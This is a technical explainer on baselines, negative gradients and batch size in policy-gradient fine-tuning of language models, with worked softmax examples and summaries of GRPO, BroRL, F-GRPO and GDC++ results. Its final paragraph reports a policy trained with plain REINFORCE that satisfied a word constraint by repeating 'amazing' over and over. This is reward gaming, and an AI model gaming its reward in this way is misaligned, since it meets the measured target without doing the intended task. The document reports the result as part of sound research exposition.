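# Negative gradients and baselines in policy-gradient fine-tuning with small batches

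## How sampled outputs are weighted in policy-gradient fine-tuning

Policy-gradient fine-tuning trains a language model on its own outputs. The model produces several outputs for a prompt, a scoring rule rates them, and a small change to the model's parameters makes the highly rated ones more probable. Developers use it to fit chat assistants to human preferences and to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. Each output's rating enters the update as a weight, a number that multiplies that output's contribution. A positive weight pushes the output's probability up, and a negative weight pushes it down. The downward part of the update is called the negative gradient.

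Many methods subtract a reference value, called the baseline, from the ratings before the update, so outputs rated below it receive a negative weight. The baseline usually doesn't change the average update over all the batches the model might have drawn, but it can determine what the model learns when each update uses only a few outputs.

### One update, step by step

A language model gives every possible output y a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments it generates one after another). These methods come from reinforcement learning, where this distribution is called the policy, written here as π(y), omitting the prompt. A checking program or a second model trained to imitate human judgements gives each output a reward R(y). The aim is to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y) R(y).

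Nobody can compute that sum, since it runs over every text the model could write. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the standard way round the difficulty. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), and therefore

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)].

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it by averaging over a sample of them. The vector ∇log π(y), known as the score, is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Each sampled output moves the parameters along its own score in proportion to its weight.

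Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of algorithms REINFORCE and wrote the update for a single draw as

change in parameters = α · (R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y),

where α is the step size and b the baseline. He had small networks of random units in mind, decades before today's language models, but the argument needs little more than a learner that draws outputs from a distribution with adjustable parameters. His main theorem is that, with one step size for all parameters, the average update is α times the gradient of expected reward, whatever the baseline, provided the baseline does not depend on the output whose weight it enters.

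### What a baseline changes

The proof takes two lines:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b · E[∇log π(y)] = 0 for any b independent of y.

Because probabilities sum to one, the expected gradient of an output's log-probability is zero when outputs are sampled from the policy. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward R(y) therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, provided b does not depend on the sampled output y. The baseline may depend on the prompt, on earlier batches, or on the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out these options for language models. The difference R(y) − b is called the advantage, and when b is the policy's mean reward, it measures how far an output's reward is above or below that mean.

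The baseline does change the variance of the update. For n independent draws from the current policy and a fixed b, Han and Hu's result reads, with s for the score,

variance = (E[(R − b)² ‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖²) / n.

Suppose all rewards lie between 9 and 10. With a baseline of b = 0, every sampled output gets a weight of at least 9, so the update mostly raises the probability of whatever the batch happened to contain. The informative differences between outputs are at most 1. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 reduces noise by removing the weight the outputs share, and it also gives negative weights to outputs with rewards below 9.5.

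The variance is smallest at b = E[R‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²], an average of the reward that gives more weight to outputs with long score vectors. The plain mean reward is optimal only if R and ‖s‖² are uncorrelated. Han and Hu doubt that this holds for language models, because ‖s‖² grows with the length of the text, which tends to correlate with reward. It is less clear how much worse the mean performs. Williams cites simulations by Peter Dayan from 1990 in which learning was only slightly faster with the variance-minimising baseline.

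### Weights from rewards

The simplest weight is the reward itself. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, an update without a baseline has no negative weights. It trains the model on the correct answers and ignores the wrong ones. This amounts to rejection sampling fine-tuning, which keeps only the model's correct outputs and trains on them.

To get advantages one needs a baseline for each prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method, learns one with a second network of about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model draws a group of G outputs, and their average reward serves as the baseline. In its simplest form the advantage of output i is

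A_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G).

If one of four sampled answers to a problem is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting this mean as a baseline gives the correct answer a weight of +0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of −0.25. Without the baseline, the wrong answers would have zero weight and would not affect the update. If all four answers earn the same reward, subtracting the baseline makes every weight zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

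The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns the weights in this example into about +1.73 and −0.58. Full GRPO limits how far repeated updates on one group can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model. The group mean violates the independence condition because it includes the reward of the output being weighted, but in the simplest form of the method this only rescales the update.

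### Weights from a target distribution

A model can also be trained to match a target distribution p instead of maximising a reward. Each sampled output y is then weighted by the importance weight p(y)/π(y), which exceeds 1 when the model produces y less often than the target would. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of training and shows that their updates have the same form, with this ratio in place of the reward.

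The average reward rises as training succeeds, but training cannot raise the average of p(y)/π(y), the ratio of the target's probability to the policy's. Under the policy, that average is Σ π(y) · p(y)/π(y) = 1 for any policy that can produce everything the target can. The natural baseline is therefore known in advance, and subtracting 1 gives a negative weight to exactly those outputs that the model produces more often than the target does. Often we know the target only up to a constant, as P(y) = Z · p(y). The weights are then P(y)/π(y), and the baseline is Z, which we have to estimate.

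A common choice of target is the reward-tilted distribution,

p(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and β sets how strongly the reward counts. A small β concentrates the target on the best outputs, and a large β keeps it near the starting model. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, used this target to train diffusion language models, which fill in masked text in any order instead of writing from left to right. They estimate Z from the sample: they exponentiate each output's log-weight and divide by the sum over all outputs drawn for the prompt. Every weight comes out positive, the worst output's included.

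### Reverse and forward KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far the policy is from the target. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value can change if their order is swapped.

The reverse KL, KL(π‖p) = E_π[log(π(y)/p(y))], averages over the policy's own outputs. It heavily penalises outputs that the target makes rare, but only lightly penalises the policy for never producing some good outputs. A policy that cannot fit the whole target therefore tends to settle on one mode (a cluster of similar outputs with noticeable probability) and neglect the rest. Ordinary reward training also minimises a reverse KL if it includes a penalty of β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) for departing from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues prove this with the identity KL(π‖p) = log Z − (1/β) · E_π[R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))], where p is the reward-tilted target.

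The forward KL, KL(p‖π) = E_p[log(p(y)/π(y))], averages over the target's outputs. It is large wherever the target puts probability and the policy has almost none, so the policy has to cover every mode, even if that puts some probability on poor outputs in between. Nobody has samples from p, so training samples from π and weights each output by p(y)/π(y), which gives the descent direction E_p[∇log π(y)] = E_π[(p(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y)]. Because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative, forward KL training without a baseline never gives an output a negative weight, however bad the output is. Zhu and colleagues choose forward KL because they want the model to keep a variety of solutions, and they subtract a baseline from the weights so that some become negative.

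### Batch size, group size and the age of the samples

A batch is everything that goes into one update, and a group is the part of the batch that answers a single prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 outputs per question and a training batch size of 1,024, which makes 16 questions per update if the batch size counts outputs. A batch of 1,024 outputs could also contain four answers to each of 256 questions. Both batches average out noise in the parameters that all prompts share, but four answers provide much less information than 64 about how the model might answer a given question. By small batches, Zhu and colleagues mean too few outputs per prompt.

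Samples are on-policy when they come from the current model and off-policy when they come from an older or different one. Off-policy data are hard to avoid. Generating text is slow, so batches are often reused. Lambert says it is common to take one to four gradient steps on each batch, and the samples are out of date after the first step. Han and Hu note that samples can also be off-policy because large systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can give different token probabilities for identical parameters. Stale samples can hurt performance. *DeepSeekMath* compared rejection sampling from the initial model with rejection sampling from the current one. The two did about equally well early on, but the current model's samples gave clearly better results later.

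The usual correction is again an importance weight, this time with the current policy π as the target. Multiplying each term by π(y)/μ(y), where μ is the distribution that produced the samples, preserves the zero-mean identity, because E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y)) ∇log π(y)] = E_π[∇log π(y)] = 0. The identity generally fails without the ratio, and also if the ratio is capped to keep extreme values out of the update, as it is in many implementations. When the identity fails, a constant baseline shifts the average update as well as its variance. For distribution matching on old samples, Korbak and colleagues therefore replace the constant baseline Z with Z · π(y)/μ(y).

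### Equal on average, different in training

With fresh samples and an independent baseline, the average update is the same for any value of b, including 0, so the theory gives no basis for choosing one. Williams counted this among the limitations of his analysis, since experiments had already shown that the baseline could greatly change the speed of learning and sometimes its outcome. His simplest example has two possible outputs, both with positive reward, and one adjustable parameter.

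Suppose the better output earns a reward of 2, the worse earns 1, and the model currently chooses each with probability 0.5. If the parameter is the log-odds of the better output, the score is +0.5 when the model draws the better output and −0.5 when it draws the worse. With no baseline (b = 0) and a step size of 1, drawing the better output moves the parameter by +1 and drawing the worse moves it by −0.5, for an average of +0.25. With b = 1.5, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5, and either draw moves the parameter by +0.25. The average update is the same in both cases, but without the baseline, an update from a single draw has a 0.5 probability of moving the parameter in the wrong direction.

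The baseline makes less difference with larger batches. No update goes the wrong way with the baseline at any batch size, but without it about one in ten does in batches of 16 draws, and fewer than one in a hundred in batches of 64.

Wrong steps may not average out over many updates, because each batch is sampled from the model produced by the previous update. A wrong step makes the worse output more probable, so the model samples it more often and, with b = 0, each sample raises its probability again. Once chance has brought the better output's probability close to zero, the model hardly ever samples it and has little chance to recover. Williams compares the process to a random walk that drifts towards the better output but can still end at the worse one. Equality of expectation applies to a single update from a fixed model and does not extend to a whole run.

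Something similar seems to happen in large models. Zhu and colleagues trained on Sudoku puzzles with a small batch and saw no improvement from positive-only weights, while the reward rose with each of the three weight baselines they tried. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of noise, since at least one of those baselines also changes the average update by pushing the model away from a second distribution tilted towards low reward. Noise between two outputs is also only part of their explanation. They argue that in a large and varied batch, bad outputs lose probability even with positive weights, because the batch also contains good outputs with larger weights. In a small batch the good outputs may be missing, and then raising the probability of the bad ones can lower the probability of good outputs that the model never sampled.

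## A model with three outputs, worked by hand

A model with three possible outputs is enough to check Zhu and colleagues' argument about small batches by hand. The outputs are A, which is good, and B and C, which are bad. The model has one adjustable number for each output, its logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k). Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the probabilities. In a real language model the logits depend on parameters that many outputs share, but it is easier to add that complication later.

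### The update for one batch

For a softmax over separate logits, the score has a simple form. The gradient of log p(y) with respect to z_j is 1[y = j] − p_j, where 1[y = j] equals 1 if y is the output j and 0 otherwise. A batch of N samples y_i with weights w_i and step size η therefore changes the logits by

Δz_j = (η/N) Σ_i w_i (1[y_i = j] − p_j).

Write W for the mean weight of the batch and W_j for the part of that mean that fell on output j, so that the W_j add up to W. The update becomes

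Δz_j = η (W_j − W p_j).

When the weights are positive, the update lowers each logit j by ηW p_j, whether or not the batch contains output j, and raises the logits of the sampled outputs by ηW_j. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) points out that the changes add up to zero. Among the outputs the batch misses, the logits of the most probable ones fall the most.

To get from logits to probabilities, we subtract the average logit change, with each output counted by its probability. To first order,

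Δlog p_j = Δz_j − Σ_k p_k Δz_k.

An output can thus become more probable while its logit falls, provided the average logit falls further. For an output j that is absent from the batch, W_j = 0, and the two formulas combine to

Δlog p_j = η [W (κ − p_j) − Σ_k p_k W_k], where κ = Σ_k p_k².

So an unsampled output rises when W(κ − p_j) > Σ_k p_k W_k.

Li calls κ the collision probability because it is the chance that two independent draws from the model coincide. It is also the average probability of the outputs that the model draws. If all weights are positive, dividing the condition by W turns its right-hand side into the weighted average probability of the outputs in the batch. An unsampled output then becomes more probable whenever its current probability plus that average is less than κ. This happens when the batch consists of outputs that are improbable for this model, as small batches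 often do.

For a single sample of output c with weight w, the formulas reduce to

Δlog p_c = ηw (1 − 2p_c + κ),

Δlog p_j = ηw (κ − p_c − p_j) for every other output j.

### Four batches, with and without a baseline

The model produces A with probability 0.8 and B and C with probability 0.1 each, so κ = 0.66. The weights are 1 for A and 0.2 for B and C, and η = 1. The arithmetic is the same whether the weights are rewards or importance weights like those Zhu and colleagues used for diffusion models. The expected weight is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.84.

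Suppose the batch contains only B. The logits of A, B and C change by −0.16, +0.18 and −0.02. The average change, weighted by probability, is −0.112, and subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of −0.048, +0.292 and +0.092. The good output, A, loses probability, and both bad ones gain. C gains even though the model did not sample it and its logit fell, because A's logit fell much further and A holds most of the probability. The step is large for a first-order formula, but the exact new probabilities, 0.758, 0.133 and 0.109, moved in the same directions.

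Subtracting the expected weight changes B's weight to 0.2 − 0.84 = −0.64, which multiplies all three changes by −3.2. The changes are now +0.154 for A, −0.934 for B and −0.294 for C. The good output, A, rises and both bad outputs fall, even though the batch contains only B.

| Batch | Baseline | Change in log p(A), good | Change in log p(B), bad | Change in log p(C), bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | none | −0.048 | +0.292 | +0.092 |
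| B | expected weight, 0.84 | +0.154 | −0.934 | −0.294 |
| A | none | +0.060 | −0.240 | −0.240 |
| A | expected weight, 0.84 | +0.010 | −0.038 | −0.038 |
| A and B | none | +0.006 | +0.026 | −0.074 |
| A and B | group mean, 0.6 | +0.060 | −0.340 | −0.140 |

A positive advantage raises the sampled action's logit and lowers every other logit. With only two outputs, the probabilities change in the same directions, but with three they may not, as the first row of the table shows. This is easy to miss when reasoning about logits alone. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, for example, states that a positive advantage raises the sampled action's probability and lowers that of every other action.

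A good sample in the batch doesn't always prevent the problem. In a batch with one A and one B, B's weight is a fifth of A's, yet without a baseline B's log-probability rises by 0.026 and A's by only 0.006. This happens because the factor 1 − 2p_c + κ is 0.06 for A and 1.46 for B, so a unit of weight on B raises B's log-probability about 24 times as much as a unit of weight on A raises A's. An output that already has probability 0.8 has little room to rise. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) derive the limiting case in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*: if a token has probability 1 − ε, one update changes that probability by an amount proportional to ε².

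With the group mean of 0.6 as baseline, the weights are +0.4 and −0.4, and the changes become +0.06, −0.34 and −0.14. If a batch contains only B, the group mean equals B's weight, so the update is zero. This prevents the harmful step, whereas using the expected weight as baseline reverses it.

The baselines that don't depend on the sample still give the same change on average, as expected from the theory. If we average the single-draw changes with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, A's log-probability rises by 0.038 and those of B and C each fall by 0.154, whether b is 0 or 0.84. Without a baseline, almost all the useful change comes from the 80 percent of draws that are A, and the other 20 percent undo part of it.

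### The implicit penalty of a large batch

As the batch grows, W_j approaches p_j w_j and W approaches the expected weight w̄ = Σ p_k w_k. The logit change approaches

E[Δz_j] = η p_j (w_j − w̄).

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression for game-playing agents: the expected change in an action's logit is its probability times its advantage. The derivation has no explicit baseline, but w̄ acts as one, so a large batch pushes down outputs with below-average weight even if every weight is positive. In the example, the expected logit changes are +0.128 for A and −0.064 for each bad output.

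The penalty on B comes almost entirely from draws of A. Each draw of A lowers B's logit by 0.1, which contributes −0.08 on average. Draws of C contribute another −0.002. Draws of B contribute +0.018, because their weights are positive and each one raises B's logit. The sum is −0.064. Zhu and colleagues' claim about large and varied batches is correct here.

### How large the batch has to be

The penalty is useful only if it is larger than the sampling noise. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on classification tasks, notes that a larger batch reduces this noise but does not remove it.

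For an improbable output j, most of the variance comes from the rare batches that contain j. One sample's contribution to the logit then has a variance of about p_j w_j². The expected penalty equals one standard error when p_j (w̄ − w_j) = w_j √(p_j/N), which gives

N ≈ (1/p_j) · (w_j / (w̄ − w_j))².

The required batch is larger when the probability p_j is small or the weights differ little compared with their size. The formula is rough at p_j = 0.1, so the full variance is better for the three-output model. With weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, the penalty on B's logit matches the noise at N ≈ 2. With weights of 10, 9 and 9, this takes N ≈ 1,160, because the shared part of the weight is much larger than the differences. Subtracting the expected weight of 9.8 reduces N to about 7.

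Individual texts are also far less probable than 0.1. For a bad output with probability one in a million and the original weights, the formula gives almost 100,000 samples. No one draws that many answers to one prompt at each step, so the implicit penalty can work on such texts only if the probabilities of similar texts move together.

Many steps are still wrong even when the noise matches on average. Without a baseline, B's probability rises in 20 percent of single draws, 20 percent of batches of two, about 7 percent of batches of four and about 2 percent of batches of eight. With a baseline of 0.84, it never rises, because each of the three possible draws lowers it.

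In the original example, subtracting the mean reward of 0.84 nearly triples the variance of the logit update, from 0.035 to 0.096 for a single draw. The variance rises because the weight on the bad outputs grows in size from 0.2 to 0.64, and those outputs have the long score vectors. The steps are more uneven, but they all go in the right direction. Any baseline between 0.2 and 1 keeps the directions right in this model, since it makes A's weight positive and the other two negative. The mean is therefore a safe choice for the signs. The variance-minimising baseline that Han and Hu describe is about 0.31 here, which is also in that range, and it cuts the variance to about 0.002, far below what the mean gives.

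### Why the batch must also be diverse

If all 64 samples in a batch are B, then W and W_B are both 0.2, and the update is the same as for a single B, regardless of N. Adding C doesn't create an implicit penalty either. With B and C in equal numbers and no baseline, each gains 0.192 in log-probability and A loses 0.048. The implicit penalty requires the batch to include outputs with higher weights.

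Independent draws from a model that often succeeds will usually include good answers, but draws on a hard prompt may not. If good answers have a total probability of 0.01, a group of 16 contains none 85 percent of the time, and a group of 64 contains none about half the time. The other prompts in the batch cannot make up for the missing answers as long as each prompt has its own logits.

A baseline from outside the batch can supply the missing comparison. If the algorithm uses earlier batches to estimate the expected weight, it can treat 0.2 as a poor weight even when the current batch contains nothing better. But the estimate has to be roughly accurate, and for a hard prompt the expected weight may itself be close to the weight of a bad output.

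### Where the probability goes

A negative weight makes the sampled output less likely without specifying what should replace it. Suppose the sampled output is bad, has probability 0.8 and gets a weight of −1. The other two outputs, one good and one bad, each have probability 0.1. The single-draw formula gives −0.06 for the sampled output and +0.24 for each of the others. The good output gains no more than the bad one because the update doesn't distinguish between them.

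If the unsampled outputs differ in probability, a negative weight benefits the more probable ones more. The formula gives |w|(p_c + p_j − κ), which increases with p_j and can be negative for improbable outputs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the term "squeezing effect" for the way a negative gradient moves probability from unlikely outputs to likely ones. RRV and colleagues also prove that, if a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, lowering the probability of one moves most of what it loses to the others in that group. They see this as an advantage for models that can solve a problem in several ways, because the alternatives to a failed step are then plausible.

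In the first example, the baseline worked because of the squeezing effect. A was both good and dominant, so probability taken from B went to A, and even C lost some. The result is worse if the dominant output is bad. Suppose A and B are bad with weight 0.2, C is good with weight 1, and the probabilities are still 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The expected weight is now 0.28. If the batch contains only B, subtracting this baseline gives B a weight of −0.08. The dominant bad output A then rises by 0.019 in log-probability, and the good output C falls by 0.037. Without the baseline, C would have risen by 0.092 and A would have fallen by 0.048, so positive-only weights happen to give the better step here.

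In this second example, the average over draws still favours C, and a batch that contains A would usually help C. But a single negative weight reliably raises the probability of good outputs only if they are already likely under the model. Some methods cause larger losses of probability on correct answers in practice, and these losses are among the harms of negative gradients.

### When outputs share parameters

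A language model's parameters are shared across all texts, instead of each text having its own logit, so a change made for one sample also changes outputs that resemble it. To represent this in the three-output model, suppose B and C contain the same mistake, and add an extra parameter s to both of their logits. The gradient with respect to s is the sum of the gradients with respect to those two logits.

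If the batch contains only B with weight 0.2, the separate logits change by −0.16, +0.18 and −0.02 as before, and s rises by 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. With s included, B's logit rises by 0.34 and C's by 0.14, and the log-probabilities change by −0.080, +0.420 and +0.220. C, the unsampled bad output, now rises more than twice as much as it did with separate logits. Sharing s also strengthens the effect of the baseline. Subtracting 0.84 from the weight makes the changes +0.256, −1.344 and −0.704, so penalizing B also lowers C, the other instance of the mistake.

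Sharing a parameter also breaks the tie between the two unsampled outputs when the sampled bad output has probability 0.8 and a weight of −1. If the unsampled bad output shares a parameter with the sampled one, it rises by 0.23 and the good output rises by 0.33. If the good output shares the parameter instead, it rises by 0.23 and the unsampled bad output rises by 0.33.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives the general version. The change in log-probability is still a logit change minus its probability-weighted average, but each sample's gradient now also affects other outputs and contexts through the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly a parameter change made for one text affects another. Part of this kernel depends on the similarity between the model's internal features, the vectors from which it computes its logits.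 Across different samples, Tomihari found that these vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means identical directions. If the features never point in opposing directions, this part of a positively weighted update favours the sampled token over all others in any context. Repeated positively weighted updates therefore tend to make the model more confident in what it already produces.

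The spread can be unhelpful with negative weights too. Zabounidis and colleagues studied agents in games where an action, such as going down a staircase, may be impossible in most situations and essential in a few. Training lowers the action's probability wherever it fails. Because situations share features, its probability at staircases also drops before the agent has ever reached one. For a simplified model, they proved that this probability is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the total push-down carried over by the shared features. In deep networks, they found feature correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between visited and unvisited situations, enough for the effect to occur.

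Whether sharing parameters helps a language model thus depends on which outputs resemble each other. *TraPO* (2025), which proposes a way to train reasoning models with few labelled answers, assumes in its analysis, but does not show, that the gradients of correct answers to similar questions align, those of incorrect answers align, and the two kinds are nearly orthogonal. Under that assumption, lowering the probability of sampled mistakes also lowers the probability of unsampled ones and largely spares correct answers. The assumption seems unlikely to hold everywhere, because a solution with one slip in the last line shares most of its text with a correct one.

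### Splitting the change into sampled and unsampled parts

In practice, developers often use the group mean and have to decide how many outputs to draw per prompt. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, argue for hundreds. They consider a softmax with many correct and incorrect outputs and calculate how one update changes the total probability of the correct ones. Let Q₊ and Q₋ be the total probabilities of correct and incorrect outputs, and let R₊ and R₋ be their rewards. Let a₊ and a₋ be the sums of squared probabilities over the sampled correct and incorrect outputs, and u₊ and u₋ the same sums over the unsampled ones. Their result is

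ΔQ₊ = (η/N) [(R₊ − S) Q₋ a₊ + (S − R₋) Q₊ a₋ + S (Q₊ u₋ − Q₋ u₊)],

where S adds up reward times probability over the distinct outputs in the sample.

The first two terms come from sampled outputs and are never negative if correct outputs earn at least 0 and incorrect ones at most 0. The third comes from unsampled outputs and can have either sign. If S is positive, the update lowers the logits of all unsampled outputs, which hurts if the probability of the unsampled correct outputs is concentrated on a few of them. On average, an output with probability p adds p²(1 − p)^N to the unsampled sums, which shrinks as N grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that the total probability of correct outputs rises if the sample is large enough.

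The condition on the rewards matters for positive-only weights. If bad outputs have a weight of 0.2, the second term can also be negative. With only B in the batch of the three-output model, A's probability falls by 0.038 to first order. Liu and colleagues' formula, rescaled to the REINFORCE step, attributes 0.014 of this to the sampled output and 0.024 to the unsampled ones. Their guarantee for the sampled part doesn't cover algorithms that reward every output a little.

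The rescaling is necessary because the paper's update differs slightly from REINFORCE. It changes the logits by (η/N) p_j (R_j − S), with a reward of 0 for unsampled outputs. In effect, it counts each distinct sampled output once and multiplies its weight by its probability. Rare outputs therefore have much less influence than in REINFORCE, where a rare bad output with a small positive weight caused most of the damage. The theorem explains why coverage matters, but it probably understates how much harm a small batch can do.

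Liu and colleagues also simulated a softmax with 128,000 outputs, 10,000 of them correct, using rewards of +1 and −1 and the batch mean as a baseline. They compared batch sizes from 4 to 51,200 over 1,000 steps. The correct outputs gained probability faster with larger batches, and no correct output lost probability at the largest batch sizes.

For the language-model experiment, Liu and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of training with 16 outputs per prompt. They continued training with either 16 or 512 outputs per prompt. With 16, the average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.02 in about 134 hours. With 512, it reached 62.85 in about 123 hours and 63.03 in 174. Scores on programming and logic puzzles followed the same pattern. The gains are modest, and they can't all be due to the unsampled term. The run with 512 used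 a quarter as many prompts per step but eight times as many outputs per step, and a higher learning rate. The hardware also generated text twice as fast in that run, which had drawn about 14 million outputs after 123 hours, against about 10 million after 134 hours for the run with 16. Both runs subtracted the group mean, so the comparison doesn't directly test training without a baseline. Liu and colleagues tried no group sizes between 16 and 512.

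### More correct answers, fewer kinds of them

The total probability of correct outputs can rise while some of them become less likely. This happens with the table's batch of A and B if we count C, which was not sampled, as correct along with A. With the group mean as baseline, A gains about 0.048 in probability and C loses 0.014, so the correct outputs together gain 0.034.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, prove that this can happen under the update rule from *BroRL* and ask which group sizes make it likely. Two conditions have to hold. The group must contain both correct and incorrect answers, since otherwise the group mean makes every weight zero, and it must miss the rare correct answers. If the model is correct with probability μ and gives one of the rare correct answers with probability τ, the chance of both is

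(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, this probability is 0.45 for groups of two, 0.71 for groups of four, 0.66 for groups of eight and 0.19 for groups of 32. The risk is highest for intermediate sizes because very small groups often produce no update and large groups tend to include the rare answers. Many developers use intermediate sizes because larger groups take more compute to sample.

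Plyusov and colleagues repeated the simulation with 128,000 outputs, a higher learning rate and group sizes up to 131,072. The total probability of correct outputs rose at every group size. But at intermediate sizes, most individual correct outputs ended less probable than they started, and only the largest groups preserved nearly all of them.

Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO at five group sizes. Accuracy with a single answer rose from 36.2 percent with groups of two to 39.2 percent with groups of 32. They measured variety with pass@256, the probability that at least one of 256 sampled answers is correct. It was 75.0 percent with groups of two, fell to 64.1 percent with groups of eight and recovered to 70.1 percent with groups of 32. The dip is in the region the formula suggests, though they don't claim that the formula predicts its exact position in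 a language model.

The proposed remedy shrinks the whole update for prompts that the model mostly gets right, without changing the baseline. It multiplies the advantages in a group by (1 − share correct)^γ. With γ = 0.5, a group with seven correct answers out of eight keeps about 35 percent of its weight, and a group with one correct answer keeps about 94 percent. At group size eight, this raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 percent and single-answer accuracy from 37.3 to 38.6 percent. Much of the pass@256 gain seems to come from smaller steps, because ordinary GRPO with a learning rate reduced to match reached 69.2 percent. Its single-answer accuracy was 37.8 percent.

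A maze experiment also suggests that competition between correct answers to the same prompt is only part of the explanation. Plyusov and colleagues trained a small model on mazes and accepted just one path as correct in each, so there were no alternative solutions to lose. Under GRPO, the chance of finding that path in many attempts still often dropped early in training. Updates for one maze must have made the model worse at others, which is possible only because the model uses the same parameters for every maze.

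## Text generation under constraints: GDC++ across batch sizes

In 2022 Korbak and colleagues trained the same language model with and without a baseline at four batch sizes, an early direct test of how baselines and batch size interact. The model was trained to match a target distribution, so each text's weight in the gradient was an importance weight. It generated text without a prompt, so every batch was a single group of 256 to 2,048 texts.

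### The target distribution

The experiments build on Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020). A developer states a constraint, such as that every text contains the word "amazing" or that half of the texts mention a woman. GDC's target p is the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model π₀ among all those that satisfy the constraint, so that the model otherwise changes as little as possible.

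For a constraint on every text, the unnormalised target is

P(y) = π₀(y) · b(y),

where b(y) is 1 if the text satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The target drops the violating texts and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Its normalising constant Z is the share of the starting model's texts that satisfy the constraint.

For a constraint on proportions, the target is P(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λφ(y)), where φ(y) is 1 for texts with the feature and 0 for others, and λ is the value that gives the required proportion. No text has probability zero under this target.

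### From GDC to GDC++

GDC trains the policy with distributional policy gradients, which lower the forward KL divergence by giving each sampled text the non-negative weight P(y)/π(y). GDC++ subtracts the average weight, Z, as a baseline. Because Z doesn't depend on the policy, Korbak and colleagues can estimate it by averaging over all batches since the start of training. This helps when texts that satisfy the constraint are rare. A batch with no such texts has a mean weight of zero, which would be useless as a baseline, but the running average still includes the weights from earlier batches.

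In practice GDC draws its samples from a separate distribution μ, a copy of the policy that it replaces whenever the current policy is closer to the target. The weight is then P(y)/μ(y) and the baseline Z · π(y)/μ(y), a form that Zhu and colleagues later also used for diffusion models. GDC++ therefore gives each text the weight

P(y)/μ(y) − Z · π(y)/μ(y) = Z · (p(y) − π(y))/μ(y).

GDC++ gives a text a negative weight exactly when the policy produces it more often than the target does, however old the sample is. The weights also shrink as the policy approaches the target, because their mean absolute value is 2Z times the total variation distance between the two, which is zero when they match. GDC's weights have a mean of Z throughout training, so even a policy that matched the target would keep moving at random with each batch.

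### Ten tasks at one batch size

The main comparison used GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), with texts of 40 tokens and batches of 512. Six tasks put a constraint on every text, two set proportions, and two combined both kinds of constraint. The final results for the first six were as follows:

| Constraint on every text | Satisfied, GDC | Satisfied, GDC++ | KL from target, GDC | KL from target, GDC++ |
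|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.65 | 0.69 | 2.57 | 2.10 |
| Contains "WikiLeaks" | 0.75 | 0.77 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| Science vocabulary | 0.52 | 0.54 | 2.27 | 1.78 |
| Politics vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.49 | 2.70 | 2.01 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.72 | 1.66 |

Average constraint satisfaction was 0.60 with and without the baseline, but the baseline brought the policy closer to the target, lowering the mean divergence from 2.4 to 1.9. Satisfaction alone would be a poor goal, because plain REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for each satisfying text, reached 100 percent satisfaction on the "amazing" constraint by repeating the word over and over.

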